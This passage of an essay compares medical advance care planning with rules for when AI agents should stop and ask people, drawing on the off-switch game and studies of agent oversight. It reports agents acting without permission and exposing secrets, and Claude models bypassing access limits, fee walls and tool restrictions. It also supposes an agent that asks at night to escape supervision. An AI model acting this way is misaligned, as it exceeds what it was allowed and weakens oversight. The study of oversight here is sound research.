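They also think a P4's recommendation should sometimes differ from what the patient would have said. If a man would have refused an injection only because he was terrified of needles, they think the P4 should recommend the treatment that fits his deeper values. That may well be right for him, but it makes the P4 much harder to test. When it disagrees with a patient's actual answer, it may have made a mistake or it may have correctly discounted a passing fear, and comparing predictions with answers can't show which.

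Some commentators have suggested that a P4 could draft an advance directive while the person is still well, and the person could then correct and approve it. This would avoid much of the difficulty. Long before the heart failure, the patient who refused ventilation might have received the draft instruction "No long-term ventilation, but a few days for a treatable problem would be acceptable", and changed it or signed it. It would then be the patient's own decision. The patient might still sign carelessly, and the draft could cover only situations that the model had included or the patient had thought to add.

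The same approach suits AI systems, because they can usually still ask the people they act for. If an assistant predicts that its user would want a file deleted, it can show them the prediction before deleting anything. A developer that skips this step because the predictions are usually right saves the user some trouble, but also makes a decision the user could have made.

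## Settling in advance who decides later

People could settle in advance which decisions an AI should ask about and whom it should ask, and leave the answers until each case arises. An assistant that checks with its user before deleting a file, for example, doesn't need to be told beforehand whether the user wants to keep it. Some doctors have wanted to reorganise planning for serious illness along these lines since 2010, and AI researchers now propose something similar for AI *agents*, systems that carry out tasks by taking many actions on their own.

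### Preparing patients and families

Sudore and Fried thought that advance care planning should prepare patients and surrogates to make decisions with doctors when the decisions arise, instead of getting patients to choose treatments early, on incomplete information, as doctors were trying to do. They thought doctors should treat any written directive as one piece of information among several.

The doctor first asks whom the patient trusts to make decisions, and checks that this person is willing. Then the doctor asks about illnesses the patient has had or has watched others go through, and what the patient would hope for or fear in that situation. Sudore and Fried prefer these questions to ones about feeding tubes because patients care most about the state a treatment will leave them in. As the illness progresses, the doctor asks again whether the patient is adapting to it or has had enough.

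The last conversation is about how much freedom the surrogate should have. The doctor asks what should happen if the medical advice differs from what the patient has told the family, and whether there are any decisions that nobody should change. Surrogates often feel guilty when they can't keep to a wish, such as a wish to die at home, and permission to depart from it may make the guilt easier to bear.

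That conversation would have helped the patient with heart failure. If the patient had said "then listen to the doctors", the daughter could have agreed to a few days on a ventilator even though nobody had mentioned heart failure. If the patient had said "no machines, whatever they tell you", the doctors would have known the refusal covered heart failure too. Either answer would also have covered pneumonia and other emergencies that nobody had listed.

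Such questions can unsettle a refusal that sounded final. *Advance Care Planning (ACP) vs. Advance Serious Illness Preparations and Planning (ASIPP)* describes a visit to a fit older woman who said firmly that she would never want to be on machines. When her visitor asked whether it would be worth it temporarily, if she had a chance of getting back to normal, she no longer looked determined but almost panicked. Apparently she had not realized that a person could come off the machines.

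### The dispute over whether planning works

Morrison, Meier and Arnold, three specialists in the care of seriously ill patients, argued in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (2021) that decades of effort on advance care planning had failed. They cite five large trials with about 15,000 patients in total, including people with cancer or heart failure and nursing home residents. None found a meaningful difference in patients' quality of life, their use of health care, or whether their care matched their goals. One of the five compared directive forms with different default answers, so it is weaker evidence about planning itself, but the other four are hard to dismiss.

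Morrison and colleagues make much the same argument about planning as Fagerlin and Schneider did about living wills, but with eight steps instead of five. The added steps include surrogates following the patient's wishes instead of their own, and health systems providing the resources for the care patients want. They also think planning can do harm. When COVID-19 overwhelmed hospitals, some staff made treatment decisions from written directives without talking to the patient or the surrogate, which is most tempting when people are too busy to ask for a new judgment.

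Their alternative is to have people appoint a surrogate in advance and to put the remaining effort into better conversations when a real decision comes up. This is close to what Sudore and Fried had proposed. The disagreement is mostly about whether conversations held long before the decision are worth having. The hosts of the podcast GeriPal brought together guests who disagreed about planning, and were surprised by how much the guests agreed on.

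Sudore has defended early conversations in *What Clinicians and Researchers Should Know About the Evolving Field* (McMahan, Hickman and Sudore, 2024). Both sides rely on the same review of recent trials, which McMahan and Sudore wrote with a colleague. Morrison and colleagues cite its finding of no link between planning and care that matched patients' goals. McMahan and colleagues cite its findings that more than 70% of the trials of written materials, videos and guided discussions for patients had positive results, and that planning nearly always reduced surrogates' anxiety, depression and grief. Both sets of findings can be true because they concern different outcomes.

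McMahan and colleagues also object that researchers have no validated way to measure whether care matched a patient's goals. Many studies judge this afterwards from medical records, although the patient may have changed their mind since the last entry. The objection is fair, but the lack of a good measure also makes it hard to show that planning improves care. The benefit to surrogates is better established and matters in itself. But a family can be at peace with a choice that the patient would have hated, so this benefit doesn't show that surrogates made better decisions.

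The best evidence for preparation comes from trials of PREPARE for Your Care, a website that Sudore helped create. It guides people through choosing a surrogate and discussing their values. According to McMahan and colleagues, its users were about 50% more likely to report getting the care they wanted. But these patients could still speak for themselves, so the result doesn't show what happens to those who can't. The trials on both sides also mostly compare planning with ordinary care. Researchers would have to randomly assign patients to preparation or written instructions to find out whether preparation works better.

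Even a well-prepared family can end up relying on an old remark. McMahan and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old woman with advanced cancer who suddenly can't breathe. With no preparation, her daughter tells the doctors to do everything, and the woman dies after a painful week in intensive care. In the other version, the doctors find a note that she didn't want to be "hooked up to machines like my mom was in the end". Her sister confirms it, and the doctors keep her comfortable. But McMahan and colleagues don't say why she couldn't breathe. If the cause was treatable, her note is as unclear as the lung cancer patient's refusal, and the sister needs to ask what is wrong before she confirms it.

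### When it pays to ask

The standard mathematical argument for letting a human decide comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). A robot is considering an action. It can take the action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. If U is the action's value to the human, and switching off is worth 0, the robot's options are worth:

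- acting at once: E[U], the average value of the action
- switching off: 0
- asking: E[max(U, 0)], because a human who knows U will stop the action whenever U is negative.

Asking is never worth less than the better of the other two options. For example, if an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If a human who judges perfectly can veto the action, the bad outcome is worth 0 instead of −50, so asking is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

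Real people make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer at rate e, they sometimes block the good action and sometimes allow the bad one:

value of asking = 0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 50 × e = 9 − 14e

This falls below 4 when e is above 5/14, or about 36%. Waiting for an answer also has a cost, c, and asking then pays only if e is below (5 − c)/14:

| Cost of delay | Highest error rate at which asking still pays |
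|---|---|
| 0 | 36% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | Asking never pays |

The human needs to be more reliable when the stakes are higher. If the bad outcome is −500 instead of −50, acting alone is worth −41, so the robot should never act alone. Asking is worth 9 − 59e, which is better than doing nothing only if the human's error rate e is below about 15%. A person facing a strange case for the first time may not be that reliable.

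The argument also depends on the robot's uncertainty being accurate. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time, and the robot estimates the chance of a bad outcome at 1% when it is really 10%. By that estimate, acting is worth 9.4 and asking about 8.9, so the robot acts. In fact, acting is worth 4 and asking 7.6. An AI system's confidence comes partly from judgments that people gave in training. If those judgments left out the case at hand, the system may be confident when it should ask. The model also assumes that the robot aims at what people want, and developers can't be sure that a trained system does. These are good reasons to write down when a system must stop instead of leaving that to the system's calculation.

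### Writing down when to stop

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, start from the problem that nobody can watch an agent's every action without losing the benefit of having one. Their example is an agent that handles the email of a professor who leads a research group, dealing with dozens of messages an hour. They propose that the professor write a *normative agenda* before the agent starts, with four kinds of content:

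- purposes, such as answering routine messages and scheduling meetings
- constraints on what the agent may do, such as which documents it may send
- considerations to weigh when the rules don't settle a case, such as her duty to her students
- *escalation conditions*, which are rules fixed in advance that say when the agent must stop and ask a human. They might cover high stakes, unfamiliar cases, uncertainty, or a worrying pattern across many actions.

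The professor later reads the record of what the agent did and revises the agenda. Over one week, for instance, the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, but most of them are with students, who tend to ask at short notice. The professor had never written that students should get priority because she did not realize she needed to until she saw the pattern.

Revision works here because she can still meet the students. In another of the paper's examples, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to several people who each had a reason to want it, and she can't take it back. Baum and colleagues suggest testing a draft agenda in simulation, which would catch some of these cases. But for irreversible actions, the agenda has to be right the first time, like any other advance judgment.

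The paper distinguishes failures by where they arise, which also helps decide who has to answer for them:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda leaves out something the principal's role required | The principal |
| Translation | The software can't turn the agenda into a form the agent can use | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent doesn't act on the agenda | The provider |
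| Inspection | Nobody reads the record properly, or the record is unreadable | The principal or the provider |

Baum and colleagues think the principal owes those affected an explanation even when she did everything right, because she had the chance to take precautions. She deserves blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

One worry is that these measures create an illusion of control, since an organisation could write an agenda, keep logs and hold review meetings without affecting what its agents do. Baum and colleagues reply that a real agenda contains reasons as well as rules, that real inspection looks for patterns across many actions, and that the principal has to answer for harm even if the paperwork was in order. They accept that these requirements don't prevent empty oversight, and claim only that they make it easier to spot.

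That is a modest answer, since someone still has to look. Baum and colleagues count an agent as following an agenda only if changing the agenda would change its behaviour, so developers could run a stronger check by altering an entry and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Developers could also plant a known problem in the records and see whether the reviewer finds it. If a system can't meet the paper's requirements, Baum and colleagues would rather postpone its use than relax them.

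In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) describe *delegation envelopes*, which let an agent act alone only if it is probably doing the right task, on acceptable evidence, by a permitted method and with the necessary authority. The probability that all four conditions hold must reach a threshold, which rises or stays the same as the action gets more serious. This is a strict test, because if each condition is 95% likely to hold, independently of the others, all four hold only 81% of the time.

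The off-switch example suggests one way to set the threshold. Suppose a perfect human is available, asking them carries a loss of c, and a mistake carries a loss of L. An agent should act alone only when its expected loss from acting is smaller than c, which means its confidence has to be above 1 − c/L. With c = 1, the agent needs confidence above 80% when a mistake carries a loss of 5, 98% when the loss is 50, and 99.8% when it is 500. Probably no one could check whether an agent is right 99.8% of the time about decisions that hardly ever occur.

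Fixed limits avoid this difficulty because they give an overconfident agent no extra freedom. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent may rebook a business trip without asking if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, sort actions into those an agent may take, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. An agent that prepares patients to leave hospital could be allowed to read a patient's chart and draft instructions for a clinician to approve, but never to sign the discharge order. However, the clinician would also have to approve many drafts that were fine.

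### Whether agents do ask

All these schemes need an agent that stops when it should. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested this by removing information from 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a shared folder. They ran five AI models in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the instructions were complete, the agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to its constraints in 98.7%. They did much worse when something was missing:

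| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 31.8% |
| Context, such as which file to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 15.6% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

An agent that hasn't been told its goal soon gets stuck and sometimes asks, but one that hasn't been told its constraints can carry on as if everything were allowed. Agents with missing constraints finished as often as agents with complete instructions, but none of their runs both completed the task and respected those constraints. So agents asked least when nobody had stated a rule, which is the usual situation when a case is unforeseen.

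The test is harsh because it penalises agents for breaking rules they were never told. But some of the rules were guessable. Most employees, for example, would at least hesitate before opening a file of passwords they didn't need. In a closer look at one combination of model and harness, 134 of 141 runs without stated constraints exposed secrets or internal information.

How often agents asked also depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over all the incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. Developers may therefore be able to make agents ask more often without retraining the model. Huang and colleagues estimate that complete answers to the questions agents asked would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing.

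User reports show a similar pattern. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way the user didn't want. In 4.2% of these, the agent had taken a consequential step without asking, and in 1.2% it had asked when it should have carried on. People post about what annoys them, so these figures don't show how often either happens. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate examples of each failure. Users expected the more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice. Acting without permission was among the kinds they rated both serious and hard to notice, while they rated needless questions much less serious. If people overlook many of the actions an agent should have asked about, the true imbalance could be larger than the posts suggest.

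Agents can also fail to stop at a barrier they have clearly met. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. In three of them, Claude worked around an obstacle. It exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own browsing tool. In the fourth, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

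Cases selected because they went badly can't show how often Claude stops when it should. But a page that demands a fee is about as clear a signal to check with someone as an agent is likely to get. In Baum and colleagues' terms, ignoring a stated limit is a failure of compliance, which better-written conditions wouldn't fix. The missing constraints in AM-Bench are closer to a failure of specification, since the author could have included them if they had thought of them.

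### Whether it is easier to say when to ask

Escalation conditions, which set out when an AI should ask a person, are also judgments made in advance, so they can miss unforeseen cases just as instructions can. If people specify answers badly, they may also do a poor job of specifying when to ask. Adding a rule about when to doubt the first rule would have the same problem.

Deciding in advance when an AI should ask still takes judgment, but it is often easier than deciding what the AI should do. A rule about asking only has to separate the cases to ask about from the rest, and its author can err on the side of asking. "Ask before deleting anything" covers files that nobody had thought about, and its author doesn't need to know which ones matter. People can also know that they want to be consulted without knowing what they would say. A council that bans vehicles from its park may have no view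 on toy cars, but it can still tell the park keeper to phone before turning away a child.

Conditions like this work best when they name something observable, such as deleting, paying or signing. A rule to ask "when unsure" or "in new situations" relies on the agent to recognise those situations, and the results for missing constraints suggest that agents often don't. Observable conditions can still miss harm that builds up from actions that are each too small to mention, like the professor's declined meetings. Armesto and Kolb therefore add limits on combinations of actions, although these only cover combinations that someone has already identified as dangerous. For example, an employee might be allowed to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but not to do both for the same payment.

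A more cautious rule can also prevent less harm, because the person answering its questions may stop reading them. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which would do serious harm. A strict rule flags 9 of the 10 and 5% of the harmless actions, which makes about 500 questions. A looser rule flags 6 of the 10 and 1% of the harmless actions, which makes about 106. If someone who gets 106 questions stops 95% of the flagged harmful actions, the looser rule prevents 5.7 harms. If someone who gets 500 starts approving without reading and stops only 60%, the strict rule prevents 5.4.

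Developers can measure how many questions people answer carefully and adjust the rule for when an agent asks. Users will complain if the agent asks too much, but they are less likely to complain about questions it never asked, so the rule could easily drift towards asking too little. People can also choose the wrong person to ask, as when a patient picks a surrogate who misjudges their wishes.

So far, the case for escalation conditions rests more on argument than on evidence. Researchers could test it by having one group write instructions for an agent and another write conditions for when it should ask, then applying both to later cases. The results would suggest that conditions are easier to get right than instructions if the conditions caught most of the cases where the instructions gave a bad answer, without flagging so many others that people stopped reading the questions.

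### When nobody answers in time

An agent that asks and gets no reply still has to decide what to do. In the off-switch example, suppose a perfect human answers in time with probability q, and the agent does nothing if no answer comes. Asking is then worth 9q, so it is better than acting at once only if q is above 44%.

Doing nothing can be harmful too, as it might be when a patient can't breathe. If that harm is 20, a veto does the same harm. Asking is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 if the answer arrives and −20 if it doesn't, so the answer has to arrive at least 89% of the time for asking to be as good as acting at once. If the agent acted when nobody replied, asking would never be worse than acting at once, as long as the wait did no harm. But the agent would be unsupervised whenever people were slow to reply, and one with bad aims could get its way by asking at night, when people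 are unlikely to answer.

It is often better to pass the question to someone else or to take a step that keeps both options open. In Arora and colleagues' hospital example, the agents hand the case to the on-call clinician if a time limit passes. Armesto and Kolb's travel agent may reserve a fare, which costs little and commits nobody, while it waits for approval. It releases the reservation if it can't get an answer.

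Suppose the patient with heart failure has prepared a daughter to decide, but her phone is switched off. The doctors' closest equivalent to a reservation is a time-limited trial of the ventilator, but this patient refused the ventilator, so the fallback also needs the patient's agreement. When Sudore and Fried's doctor asks which decisions nobody should ever change, the doctor could also ask, "If we can't reach your daughter, should we start treatment and stop it later if she says so, or hold back until we find her?" Most people could answer that without having heard of acute heart failure, though they would still be answering before the emergency.
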